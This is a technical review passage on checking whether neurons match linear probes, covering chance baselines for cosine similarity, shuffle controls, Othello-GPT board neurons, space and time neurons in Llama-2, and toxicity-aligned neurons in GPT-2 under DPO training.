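All these levels assume that every direction is equally likely. Trained models are not like that. Suppose that $u$ and $v$ are independent random vectors with mean zero and covariance matrices $\Sigma_u$ and $\Sigma_v$. Then approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\cos^2(u,v)\right] \approx \frac{\text{tr}(\Sigma_u \Sigma_v)}{\text{tr}(\Sigma_u)\,\text{tr}(\Sigma_v)}$$

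where tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. If either vector has no preferred direction, this is $1/d$, as before. But if both vary equally in the same $D$ dimensions and hardly at all in the rest, it is $1/D$, and the standard deviation rises from $1/\sqrt{d}$ to $1/\sqrt{D}$. A fixed offset shared by all the vectors makes things worse, because it also moves the average cosine away from zero.

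$D$ can be far smaller than $d$. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports an effective dimensionality below 100 for activations in a stream of 8,192. Cosines between random vectors confined to 100 dimensions have a standard deviation of 0.1, nine times the 0.011 expected from the full width. The concentration isn't always that extreme. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) found that a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small used about a quarter of its width, the same quarter at every depth. That would double the standard deviation, from 0.036 to 0.072. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) also finds that the average cosines between transformer representations would be very unlikely if the vectors had no preferred directions.

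These figures describe activations, but the chance cosine depends on whether weights and probe directions are concentrated in the same dimensions. Input weights are probably concentrated to some extent in the dimensions where activations are large, because gradient descent builds their updates out of activations. A difference in means tends to be concentrated there too. A probe trained with a weak penalty can show the opposite pattern, since training steers it away from directions in which unrelated things vary, and its chance cosines could be smaller than $1/\sqrt{d}$. The formula therefore usually underestimates the chance level, by an amount that has to be measured.

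Weighting the cosine by the activations' covariance $\Sigma$ is useful, but chance can still produce large values. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) tested the weighted cosine on 24 datasets and several models. In every condition, it explained at least 93% of the variance in how well a probe worked on another dataset, while the plain cosine explained as little as 6%. However, the weighted cosine of two random directions has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{D}$, where $D = \text{tr}(\Sigma)^2/\text{tr}(\Sigma^2)$. With $D = 100$, the largest weighted cosine between a probe and 352,256 random neurons would be nearly 0.5.

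### Controls that replace the probe

The best way to find the chance level is to repeat the whole search with one ingredient made meaningless. For a probe the obvious ingredient is the labels. One shuffles them among the training examples, refits the probe, computes its cosine with every neuron and records the largest. After $B$ repetitions, the p-value of the real probe's best match is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{shuffled runs with a best match at least as good}\}}{B + 1}$$

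Recording the largest cosine from each run accounts for the number of neurons, and 19 shuffles are enough to reach $p = 0.05$. Testing each neuron separately and correcting for 352,256 tests would take about seven million shuffles. *Molecules Meet Language* (2026), a study of a model of chemical structures, also takes the largest value. It compares directions for chemical properties with a set of confound directions, and its baseline is each random direction's largest absolute cosine with any member of the set.

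The baseline from shuffled labels depends on how the labels are shuffled. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) probes 32 training checkpoints of the language model Pythia-160M for word categories. Its control shuffles labels only among tokens of similar frequency, length and vector norm. The shuffled probes can still use those properties, so a real probe must use other information to outperform them. With 20 shuffles per category, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048.

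The control also has to repeat every step that used the labels. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) studies a direction that runs from small-scale to large-scale social roles, with 20,000 permutations for each of four controls. The evidence that the roles fell in the right order was strong when the permutations shuffled the labels but kept the direction fixed, and weaker when each permutation rebuilt the direction, because rebuilding accounts for the freedom in choosing a direction. The probe's penalty, however, should stay fixed. Cross-validation on meaningless labels tends to choose the strongest penalty available, which turns the shuffled probes towards high-variance directions that the real probe may have avoided.

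A faster control skips the fitting and draws random directions from a normal distribution with the activations' covariance $\Sigma$. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses both controls to judge how far a fitted direction moves a model's readout. It calls shuffling the labels the stricter test, and only shuffling separated real effects from artefacts of the fitting. For a difference in means, the two controls should give nearly the same result, because the difference between the means of two arbitrary groups of activations has a covariance proportional to $\Sigma$. For a ridge or logistic probe, the results can differ a lot, and shuffling is the safer choice.

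Many papers still use random vectors with no preferred direction. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) uses both these and shuffled labels, with 100 draws of each. In one comparison, on Llama-3.1-8B, the fitted directions scored 0.601 on the paper's measure, while 95% of random ones fell between −0.075 and 0.075. Such a result rules out pure geometry as the explanation, but the shuffled labels are still needed because any direction fitted to these activations might score well.

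### Controls that replace the weights

Another baseline keeps the probe and randomises the neurons. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026), which studies how neurons specialise during training, keeps the length of each block of a neuron's weights but randomises the block's direction, 5,000 times per model. At most 0.000025% of the randomised neurons met the paper's main threshold for specialisation, far below the rate in trained networks. But this is a weak baseline, because training could bias neurons towards some of the same directions without making any of them specialised.

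Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, built a more demanding baseline for attention heads. They describe what a head reads by the matrix $M = W^\top W$, where $W$ holds its value weights, and compare two heads by the cosine between their matrices, treating each matrix as one long vector. For random weights they derive an expected value of

$$\frac{d_{\text{head}}}{d_{\text{model}} + d_{\text{head}} + 1} = \frac{128}{897} \approx 0.143$$

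and 1,000 simulated pairs gave the same number. They then multiply each random $W$ by the main axes of the activations, scaled by how much the activations vary along each. No formula exists for this version, so they simulate it. Against this baseline, the heads in one layer of their small language model turned out to read from subspaces that overlapped about as much as random ones, or slightly less. Their write subspaces overlapped about as much as chance or slightly more. The same recipe works for neurons: multiply random input weights by the scaled axes and compute their weighted cosines with the probe.

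Re-initialising the whole network is a poor substitute because fresh weights have no preferred direction, so they only reproduce the formula. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) rejects this control for a different reason, since the paper compares directions with gradients. Gradients are orders of magnitude larger in an untrained network, so the result would reflect a broken model. The paper instead relies on the $1/\sqrt{d}$ rule, where $d$ is the number of trained parameters, and checks the rule with a random vector.

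Neurons from other layers of the same model are a useful extra control, because they have all the directional preferences that training produces. If the probe's best match in layer 5 is no better than its best match in layers that have no plausible use for the feature, it is weak evidence. But the stream's coordinates drift with depth. Oskin scored what components in the middle of a model pass on to the components that read it. The scores had a correlation of +0.28 when both components were expressed in the reading component's coordinates, but −0.02 when the writing component was expressed in the coordinates of the model's final output and the reading component in those of its own layer. A poor match in a distant layer may therefore reflect drift, and a good one may be genuine, since features persist in the stream and several layers can read them. Comparing the same neurons with probes for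 unrelated features avoids the drift. A neuron that aligns with all of these probes probably points along a direction that everything in the model shares.

### The ceiling

Even a neuron that reads exactly the right direction won't have a cosine of 1 with the probe, because a probe trained on limited data contains noise. One can estimate the noise by training the probe several times and comparing the results.

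Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, compared the cosines between probes with those between random directions for a puzzle-solving model with 27 million parameters and a 512-dimensional state. Their Sudoku probes detect properties such as whether a digit repeats in its row. Probes trained for the same property with five different seeds had an average cosine of 0.71, against 0.035 for random directions. The seeds affected only the fitting of the probes, and the Sudoku model was a released checkpoint that they did not retrain, so we can't infer from the 0.71 whether probe directions would match across separately trained models.

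Suppose that each probe is a shared direction $u$ of length one plus independent noise at right angles to it, $p_s = u + e_s$, where the noise has squared length $\sigma^2$ and the noise of different probes is nearly perpendicular. Then

$$\cos(p_1, p_2) \approx \frac{1}{1+\sigma^2} = r, \qquad \cos(p_1, u) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}} = \sqrt{r}$$

With $r = 0.71$, each probe has a cosine of about 0.84 with the shared direction $u$, so even a neuron with input weights along $u$ would only have a cosine of about 0.84 with a probe. On average, the noise shrinks every other neuron's cosine by the same factor, so an observed 0.50 would correspond to about 0.59 without noise. Averaging the five probes raises the cosine with $u$ to 0.96, so it makes sense to compare neurons with the average.

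Some ceilings are so low that searching for a match is pointless. Rodrigues and Kang also trained probes on mazes. In the model's high-level state, probes for whether a cell is a wall were perfectly accurate and agreed at 0.79. Probes for dead ends were 83.5% accurate but agreed at only 0.02, which puts the ceiling at 0.14, a cosine that the best of 2,048 random vectors would also reach.

More often, the agreement is high but overstated. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* trains five versions of each probe, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time. The median cosine between the two least similar versions was 0.82 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.84 in Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 0.99 for differences in means. But any two versions share three quarters of their training questions and therefore some of their noise, so these numbers overstate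 the true ceiling for the probe weights.

Probes for different features can also share noise. The Sudoku probes for repeats in a row, a column and a box had cosines of about 0.95 with one another, but each had a cosine of only 0.71 with retrained versions of itself. If the noise were independent, two probes for different features couldn't have a higher cosine than two for the same feature. Probes trained with the same seed must therefore share much of their noise, so a neuron's matches with all three probes are not independent evidence.

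A second kind of shuffle can test whether the cosine between two probes is below the ceiling, rather than just below 1. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) compares directions for emotional meaning in two languages. It pools the words, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and fits a direction to each. The cosines between these directions measure how closely two fits match when there is no real difference between the groups. But retraining only reveals noise that varies from fit to fit. If every version of a probe subtracts the same distractor, the versions will match one another and still differ from the direction the model uses.

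## Neurons found by their weights in Othello-GPT and Llama-2

Nanda compared neurons with probes in Othello-GPT in 2023, and Gurnee and Tegmark did the same in Llama-2 later that year. It is easier to check what a neuron responds to in Othello-GPT, because a short program can compute the true board position after every move, while language models have no equivalent source of correct answers.

### Othello-GPT and its board probes

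In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, starting from four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if the new disc traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so a move can affect squares far from the new disc.

Othello-GPT has eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, with 2,048 neurons each. Li and colleagues trained it to predict the next move in random legal games, given only the list of moves so far. The training therefore rewards legal moves rather than good ones. Researchers still use the design as a test bed. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) looks for rule violations in such a model and reports that it has 25.3 million parameters and was trained on 20 million games.

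Li and colleagues could recover the board with small nonlinear networks, but their linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" got about a fifth of the squares wrong. Nanda worked out why. The model represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black. Let $c$ be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let $t$ be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The model's direction carries the product $ct$, which is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs". Multiplying this by the colour and averaging gives

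$$\mathbb{E}[ct \cdot c] = \mathbb{E}[t] \approx 0$$

because the players alternate. A linear probe for colour therefore finds almost nothing, although a linear probe for ownership works well. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained ownership probes on every layer. Their accuracy rose from 91% at the start of the network to 99.6% near the end, while linear probes for colour never got beyond 75%.

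There is unusually good evidence that the model uses these directions. Nanda and colleagues took 1,000 positions and added a probe direction to the stream at every layer to change one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, or the reverse. They compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors was 2.72 without the edit and 0.10 with it. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, removed a square's probe directions from the stream after layer 5 and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe scored 33%, no better than guessing, so the stream doesn't seem to hold a second linear copy of the board.

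### Neuron 1393 in layer 5

Nanda found this neuron before training the ownership probes. Some neurons seemed to be active on every other move, and neuron 1393 in layer 5 responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 when black was to move, and to the reverse when white was. This suggested the labels "mine" and "theirs". The neuron therefore did not come from a blind search through the weights, and Nanda calls it cherry-picked. But Nanda fitted the probes to board positions, not to the neuron, so the two could still have failed to match.

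The neuron's input weights clearly aligned with the directions for "C0 is blank", "D1 is theirs" and "E2 is mine" (Nanda numbers the rows from 0 to 7). These three squares lie on a diagonal, and in this state C0 is a legal move because a disc there would trap D1 between itself and E2. So the neuron seems to detect one way that C0 can be legal.

Nanda also measured how much of the neuron's input weight vector the board probes account for. There are 124 probe directions, 64 for ownership and 60 for blankness, because the four centre squares are never blank. If all directions were equally likely, about 24% of the vector's squared length would lie in the span of the probes, or a third for the best neuron in a layer. For neuron 1393 the figure is 64%, which is good evidence that the neuron takes its input from the board representation. It is weaker evidence for the specific reading, because the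 64% covers all 124 directions and the reading uses only three. Nanda also doesn't give the figure for other neurons in layer 5, many of which probably depend on the board too.

The neuron's activations mostly support this interpretation. In a sample of 50 games, the moves that activated it most always had D1 as theirs and E2 as mine. Nanda also plotted its activations separately for positions with and without the full diagonal pattern. Almost all the high activations came from positions with the pattern, but many positions with the pattern had negative activations. The pattern seems necessary but not sufficient for a high activation, so the neuron must also respond to something else. The remaining 36% of its input weights may be involved, though Nanda didn't pursue this.

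The output weights fit less well. When projected onto the directions that raise each move's score, they strongly favour C0, as expected, but also slightly favour D1. Favouring D1 makes no sense, because the neuron is active when the opponent has a disc there, and nobody can play on an occupied square. Nanda left the conflict unresolved. Layers 6 and 7 may remove the D1 part, which the projection wouldn't show because it ignores what those layers do with the neuron's output. Even if they do, the clear reading of the input weights didn't predict everything the neuron writes.

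Nanda also compared the ownership directions with the output weights of the layer 3 neurons whose activations varied most. Some had cosines of about 0.3, well above the best match of about 0.19 that random weights would produce across all neurons and squares in a layer. But a cosine of 0.3 means that only 9% of the squared length of a neuron's output weight vector lies along the probe direction, and Nanda warns that these neurons may be doing other things.

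In layer 4 the same method was misleading. Several neurons' output weights aligned with the direction for a single blank square, which suggested that each neuron computed whether that square was blank. This puzzled Nanda, because a square is blank exactly when nobody has played there, and one attention layer can establish that. Nanda and colleagues later confirmed that a probe for blank squares is already 98.9% accurate after the first attention layer. The neurons aligned even better, at 0.8 to 0.9, with the directions that raise the scores of moves, so they were probably promoting moves. Their alignment with the blank directions was not due to chance, because the blank and move directions overlap: moves are legal only on blank squares.

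### From one neuron to many

Wong found a neuron that closely resembles neuron 1393 in a separately trained model, which plays Othello on a 6 × 6 board and has a 256-dimensional residual stream. The input weights of this neuron, neuron 415 in layer 5, can be read as "F2 is empty, F3 is theirs, F4 is mine", and its output weights as "F2 is legal", which follows from those conditions under the rules of Othello.

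Larger surveys have mostly started from activations, not weights. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, counted 1,036 patterns that can make a move legal, or 15 to 18 for each square. They found 610 neurons whose activity almost perfectly indicates the presence of one of a group of patterns that make the same move legal. Singh and colleagues fitted small decision trees that predict each neuron's activation from the board, the last move and the discs it flipped. In layer 5, trees with at most four successive questions explained over 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Their example of a rule to search for is "C0 is blank, D1 is theirs, E2 is mine". So neurons like 1393 are common in this model, although more than half of the neurons in layer 5 don't fit such simple rules.

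These neurons affect the model's moves, but each one's effect is small. When Lin and colleagues ablated pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6, the probability of the corresponding move fell by 1.5% on average, and that of other squares changed by 0.03%. In layer 7, ablation raised the move's probability by 15%, so those neurons suppress the move. Singh and colleagues ablated whole groups of neurons. For each square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, removed the neurons matching one pattern, and measured the effect in positions where only one of the two patterns was present. The move's score fell by 1.61 when the pattern matching the removed neurons was present and by 0.72 when the other was. Its probability dropped below a tenth of its original value in 29% of the matching positions and 9% of the others. The neurons do some of what their rules suggest, but the model can also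 find the same moves without them. One reason may be that Li and colleagues trained it with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and so encourages redundancy.

Singh and colleagues also show that a neuron's activity alone can't establish what it writes. They ranked neurons by how reliably each was active when the disc on G2 had just flipped. Of the top four, only two had output weights that wrote "G2 is theirs".

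In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) tried to extend an explanation of one neuron to every flip on the board, but the experiment failed. The weights of neuron 1411 in layer 1, projected onto the probes, suggested that it registers a move on H7, G6 or F5 that flips the discs along the diagonal up to C2. An ablation test of one example supported this. To find neurons for other flips, Maar counted a neuron as following a flipping rule if its average activation over 10,000 games was at least 0.17 higher when the rule applied. For each move, Maar then replaced every neuron's activation with its average, except for the neurons whose rules applied, and checked whether the probe still registered the right flips. In most layers, the result was no better than replacing all the activations. Later layers did better, but so many of their neurons counted as following some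 rule that few activations were replaced. Maar concedes that there may have been a bug, but a more likely explanation is that the few clear examples were correct and the rest of the layer works differently.

### Counting neurons above 0.2

*How GPT learns layer by layer* applies the cosine comparison to a whole Othello-GPT. For each square, it counts the neurons whose weights have a cosine similarity above 0.2 with the "my colour" direction, mainly using input weights.

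Whether 0.2 is a strict threshold depends on how the weight and probe directions are distributed. If all directions were equally likely, chance would produce only about one match in every three layers, so a square with even two matching neurons would stand out. But if the weights and probes favoured the same dimensions, so that their cosines spread as widely as in a 128-dimensional stream, chance would produce about 24 matches per square in every layer. The paper gives no baseline from shuffled labels or unrelated probes, so its counts don't show which case applies.

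Even when matches are genuine, a threshold of 0.2 can select neurons that respond weakly to a large part of the board as well as neurons that test for a specific pattern. If the squares' directions were at right angles to one another, a neuron that depended equally on 25 squares and on nothing else would have a cosine of 0.2 with each, while one that depended equally on only three would have a cosine of 0.58 with each.

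The resulting maps of the board showed no clear structure, whereas maps based on sparse autoencoder features highlighted corners, edges and central squares. The paper presents this as a point in favour of sparse autoencoders, but part of the contrast may come from how the maps were made. The autoencoder maps use features chosen by how well their activity predicts a square's state, while the neuron maps use only weights.

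Singh and colleagues use a looser cutoff to score decision trees. They take the cosines between a neuron's input weights and five kinds of probe direction for each square (mine, theirs, empty, flipped and just played) and keep the directions whose cosines are more than two standard deviations from the mean. They treat these directions as the true list of what the neuron reads and compare the trees with that list. Of 320 normally distributed cosines, about 15 would pass this cutoff even if the neuron read nothing from the board, so some of the trees' apparent errors may be errors in the list.

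### Space and time neurons in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark made the comparison in a large language model, using six sets of names. Three sets are names of places, labeled with coordinates, and three are names of people, works or news stories, labeled with dates. The table shows how well linear probes predicted these labels at 60% of the model's depth. The last two columns give the error for the 70-billion-parameter model, measured for each target name as the share of names whose predictions are closer to the target's true position than the target's own prediction is. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the last column, they trained the probe without any names from the target's country, state, century or other block.

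| Dataset | Names | Variance explained, 7B | Variance explained, 70B | Error, 70B | Error with block left out, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 88% | 91% | 0.071 | 0.164 (country) |
| US places | 29,997 | 80% | 86% | 0.121 | 0.188 (state) |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 22% | 36% | 0.262 | 0.433 (borough) |
| Historical figures, year of death | 37,539 | 79% | 84% | 0.115 | 0.119 (century) |
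| Songs, films and books, release date | 31,321 | 79% | 89% | 0.105 | 0.122 (decade) |
| News headlines, publication date | 28,389 | 56% | 75% | 0.182 | 0.200 (year) |

To check the neurons that best matched the probes, they projected the saved activations onto each neuron's weight vector and plotted the result against the true coordinate or date. The projections for neuron 3610 in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B (L19.3610) have a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books.

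The paper doesn't report the cosines themselves or a chance baseline. In Llama-2-7B, the best of all the neurons would reach about 0.07 with random weights, so we can't tell directly how far the matches exceed chance. But the correlation of 0.77 allows an indirect estimate. The errors of a least-squares probe are uncorrelated with every linear readout of the activations. If $n$ is the neuron's weight vector, $y$ the true date and $\hat{y}$ the probe's prediction, then

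$$\text{corr}(n \cdot x, y) = \text{corr}(n \cdot x, \hat{y})\;\text{corr}(\hat{y}, y)$$

The probe explains 79% of the variance, so its correlation with the date is about 0.89. Dividing the neuron's correlation with the date, 0.77, by 0.89 gives a correlation of roughly 0.87 between the neuron's readout and the probe's, which is the covariance-weighted cosine between the neuron and the probe. The estimate is rough because the probe has a penalty and the 0.77 may be a rank correlation. Even if the activations vary in effectively 100 dimensions, the best of 352,256 random neurons would reach only about 0.5, so L19.3610 is very unlikely to be a chance result of the search.

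Llama-2's neurons are gated, so each has three weight vectors, and the paper doesn't specify which one gives the 0.77. It also doesn't address the fact that a neuron's activation depends on both of its input vectors. The projection onto one input vector could therefore track the date closely while the activation tracks it less well.

Gurnee and Tegmark argue that a probe trained on the labels gives an approximate upper bound on how well the model represents a date, because the probe can combine anything in the residual stream. They take a single neuron as a lower bound, because features are probably spread over many neurons and any one of them should do worse than the whole. The lower bound is the stronger half of the argument, since training on text produced a weight vector that predicts release dates nearly as well as a probe fitted to them, and that needs an explanation. But they also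 call the neurons very strong evidence that the model uses these features, which holds only if the neurons' output affects what the model does.

### Pinning and zeroing the neurons

Gurnee and Tegmark tested this in two ways. First, they gave Llama-2-7B prompts of the form "[title] by [creator] was written in 19", so that the next token would give the decade. They set neuron L19.3610 to the same value on every token, repeated this for a range of values, and recorded the probabilities of the top five next tokens. Changing this one neuron could change the predicted decade for all three works they tried, which were a song, a film and a book.

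For comparison, they pinned neurons 0 to 8 in the same layer. Choosing these arbitrarily was good, but they make an undemanding comparison. At the same pinned value, a neuron with a longer output weight vector disturbs the residual stream more, whatever it writes, and they did not choose neurons matched to L19.3610 in weight length or normal activation range. A better comparison would use neurons that disturb the model's predictions on unrelated text as much as L19.3610 does. The test also shows only that L19.3610 can shift the decade when forced to some value, not that it does so at the values it takes in ordinary text.

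In the second test, they ran the model on ordinary text from Wikipedia articles about places and entertainment. They set two space neurons and two time neurons to zero, one at a time, and listed the ten contexts where each change most worsened the prediction of the next token.

| Neuron | Largest increase in loss | Contexts that suffered most |
|---|---|---|
| L20.7573 (space) | 2.11 | All ten about climate, seven of them codes in the Köppen climate classification |
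| L20.7423 (space) | 1.97 | Mostly "Europe" or a part of it, as in "one of the oldest cities in Europe" |
| L18.9387 (time) | 2.25 | Mostly titles of songs and albums, many from the early 1990s |
| L19.3610 (time) | 1.08 | Mostly titles of songs, albums and shows, and two digits of years |

An increase of 2.11 means that the probability of the right token fell to about an eighth of what it was. The lists are coherent, and an arbitrary neuron would be unlikely to produce ten contexts about climate. But the lists don't quite show that the neurons represent space and time. A neuron for tropical climates would produce the first list as readily as a neuron for latitude, and its weights would match a latitude probe fairly well, because climate varies with latitude. The second neuron may only promote the word "Europe". Zeroing the time neurons mostly hurt the prediction of titles. This is compatible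 with a representation of time, since knowing the year helps predict a title, but zeroing a neuron for pop singles could have the same effect.

Each list also shows only the worst cases. The paper doesn't give the average increase in loss, or the same lists for neurons that don't match a probe. The results show that each neuron matters in some cases, but not how much the model relies on it for places and dates in general.

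### Coordinates or countries

The authors worried that a latitude probe might only add up separate country features. Leaving out whole countries gave what they call only weak evidence against this. Leaving out a block of dates hardly affected the probe, but this may also be weak evidence about the model. Most missing centuries lie between two that the probe was trained on, so features for overlapping periods would be enough for it to predict the dates in between.

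The neurons are better evidence against this objection than the held-out countries, because training set their weights without using any coordinates. However, a neuron that matches a latitude probe may still be tracking climate instead. Comparing places within a single country, or places with the same latitude but different climates, could help separate the two. The paper doesn't report such a test for its neurons.

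Critics have mostly criticized the probes. In *Muddles about models*, a reply published soon after the paper, Marcus accepted the results but objected that a correlation with space or time is not a causal model of either. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) responded by intervening on two other language models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo. They found that changing the spatial representations affected both next-word prediction and a task that requires geographical information. The decoding result seems robust. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) recovers a legible world map from the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, again with a ridge probe tested on held-out cities.

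The most serious challenge comes from *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026), which reran the analysis on the same places and historical figures with static word embeddings. These give each word one fixed vector based on the words that tend to occur near it, and no network processes the name. The average of the vectors for the words in a name explained 50% to 59% of the variance in coordinates and 42% to 57% of the variance in year of death. Llama-2 does much better, but Barenholtz found that its advantage is mostly in putting places in the right country and people in the right century. To measure accuracy within each country or century, Barenholtz subtracted the group's average from both the predictions and the true values and correlated the remainders. Every representation did poorly on this measure, including Llama-2's. Fixed vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which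 are different for places that share a name, matched Llama-2-7B on year of death.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It proves that regularities in word co-occurrence produce map-like and timeline-like arrangements in word embeddings, from which linear probes can read coordinates. It also finds the same patterns in larger models.

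Barenholtz explicitly does not address the neuron findings, and word statistics don't invalidate them. A neuron can still compute with information that comes from such statistics, and static embeddings have no neurons to pin or zero. But the results do affect what a matching neuron is likely to represent. If even the best linear readout of Llama-2's activations orders places poorly within a country, a neuron with nearly the same readout probably does too. A space neuron would then be better described as representing "which part of the world" a place is in than its "latitude".

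*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) reports a similar result in Llama-2-7B. An ordinary probe predicts a label chosen in advance, such as longitude. Modell's method instead searches for the functions of position or date that the activations predict best. Using the same US places and release dates, it found many such functions, some easier to predict than the coordinates or dates themselves. After a rotation that favours simple, localised patterns, many of the spatial functions picked out single US states, and the temporal ones picked out decades. Because the rotation favours such patterns, this doesn't prove that the model uses states and decades as its units. But the linear direction for longitude or time is only one of many that a neuron could match, so a search with ordinary probes would miss a neuron that responds only to Texas or the 1970s. Modell could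 also steer the release year the model gave for songs, films and books by moving the activations along the curve for time, so the model does use this larger structure.

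## Output weights and the toxicity probe

Pinning or zeroing a neuron can show that it affects a model's output, but not how much of a behaviour it accounts for. In research on toxic language, one group used neurons aligned with a toxicity probe to explain how training makes a model less toxic, and a second group then measured how much of the change those neurons produce.

### The probe and its closest neurons

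Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 4,096 ungated neurons each and a 1,024-dimensional residual stream. They trained a linear probe on 561,808 labelled comments to separate toxic from non-toxic ones. The probe took as input the last layer's residual stream, averaged over all tokens in a comment, and classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They then computed the cosine similarity between the probe direction and each neuron's output weights, and kept the 128 neurons with the highest values.

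A top-128 list would exist even if the weights were random, so the list is not evidence by itself. Lee and colleagues looked for further evidence in the tokens that each neuron promotes. By direct logit attribution, neuron $i$ changes the score of token $t$ by $a_i\,(e_t \cdot w_{\text{out},i})$, where $a_i$ is the neuron's activation and $e_t$ is the direction that raises that score. When the activation is positive, the tokens with the highest $e_t \cdot w_{\text{out},i}$ are the ones the neuron promotes most.

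| Neuron | Most promoted tokens |
|---|---|
| L19.770 (best match) | Swear words, "garbage", "trash" |
| L12.771 | "delusional", "hypocritical", "arrogant", "nonsense" |
| L18.2669 | "whining", "idiots", "stupid", "smug" |
| L16.255 | "disgrace", "shameful", "coward", "unacceptable" |
| L19.1438 | Sexual words |

This check isn't fully independent of the cosine, because the probe's own top tokens are obscenities and any vector close enough to the probe must promote obscenities too. But the lists differ from the probe's in sensible ways. For example, L16.255 promotes words of moral disapproval that could appear in a civil newspaper column.

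To see what the 128 vectors have in common, they stacked them into a matrix and applied singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the perpendicular directions that account for most of the vectors' squared length. The first direction promotes insults and swear words, and the next two promote different sets of sexual words. So the probe direction probably combines several features that the comment labels don't distinguish.

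### Subtracting a vector

Next, they subtracted a multiple of each vector from the stream at the last layer while the model continued 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. An automated tool scored the continuations for toxicity. They chose the multiples so that perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions get worse, was close to that of a model trained to be less toxic (the last row).

| Change to GPT-2 medium | Toxicity | Perplexity |
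|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Subtract the probe direction | 0.245 | 23.6 |
| Subtract the output weights of L19.770 | 0.305 | 23.3 |
| Subtract the first SVD direction | 0.268 | 23.5 |
| Preference training | 0.208 | 23.3 |

This is good evidence that these directions promote toxic text, but much weaker evidence about the neurons, because the researchers chose the size of the subtraction independently of how active L19.770 was. *Beyond Toxic Neurons* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) tested the neurons directly on the same model and prompts. Setting all 128 to zero lowered toxicity from 0.453 to 0.409, less than a third of the drop from subtracting one neuron's output weights at the end of the model. Changing the model's activations along the direction therefore has a strong effect on toxicity, but the neurons closest to the direction write only a small part of what the model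 puts there.

### The first explanation of preference training

The training in the last row is direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one preferred and one not. It adjusts the model $\pi$ to make the preferred one more likely and the other less likely, relative to a frozen copy $\pi_0$ of the original:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_- \mid x)}\right)$$

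Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_+$ and $y_-$ are the two continuations, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ determines how soon the loss levels off as the gap between the continuations grows. Lee and colleagues made 24,576 pairs from Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2 wrote the preferred continuations normally. To produce the toxic ones, Lee and colleagues pushed its activations towards what the toxicity probe classified as toxic. They therefore used the probe both to create the training data and to search for neurons, and this overlap should have favoured an explanation based on probe-aligned neurons.

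After training, every weight matrix had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, and the output weights of the 128 neurons had barely changed. But the average activations of the most aligned neurons fell on the same 1,199 prompts.

Lee and colleagues traced this to a shift in the residual stream, which training had moved out of the region where L19.770 is active. The shift came from small changes spread across many neurons in earlier layers. Most of those neurons' output weights had moved in the opposite direction to the stream, because GELU gives inactive neurons a slightly negative activation (never below about −0.17), which reverses the effect of any change to their output weights. On this account, DPO leaves the toxic neurons in place and learns an offset that keeps the stream from activating them.

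Most of this is direct observation. The inference that the model became less toxic because the aligned neurons became less active is weaker, since the same training also made small changes to everything else in the model.

### Patching only the aligned neurons

Activation patching can separate these changes. Yang and colleagues ran the original GPT-2 medium with the 128 neurons set to their average activations after DPO. Toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.404, a fifth of the reduction that DPO achieves. If the first explanation were complete, the patch should have reduced toxicity about as much as DPO does.

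Only 36 of the 128 neurons initially had positive average activations. The others were slightly negative, so they subtracted their toxic output weights, and zeroing them removes that small benefit. Zeroing only the 36 therefore did slightly better than zeroing all 128 (0.398 against 0.409). The fall in these 36 neurons' activations accounted for only 4.9% of the total drop in the probe's readout.

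In the version published in 2025, Yang and colleagues, including Lee, extended the test to Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. They trained a new last-layer probe for each model and applied DPO with the same pairs. Because the new models are larger, they doubled the list to the 256 most aligned neurons. Patching those 256 reproduced 23.9% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral, 3.1% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma.

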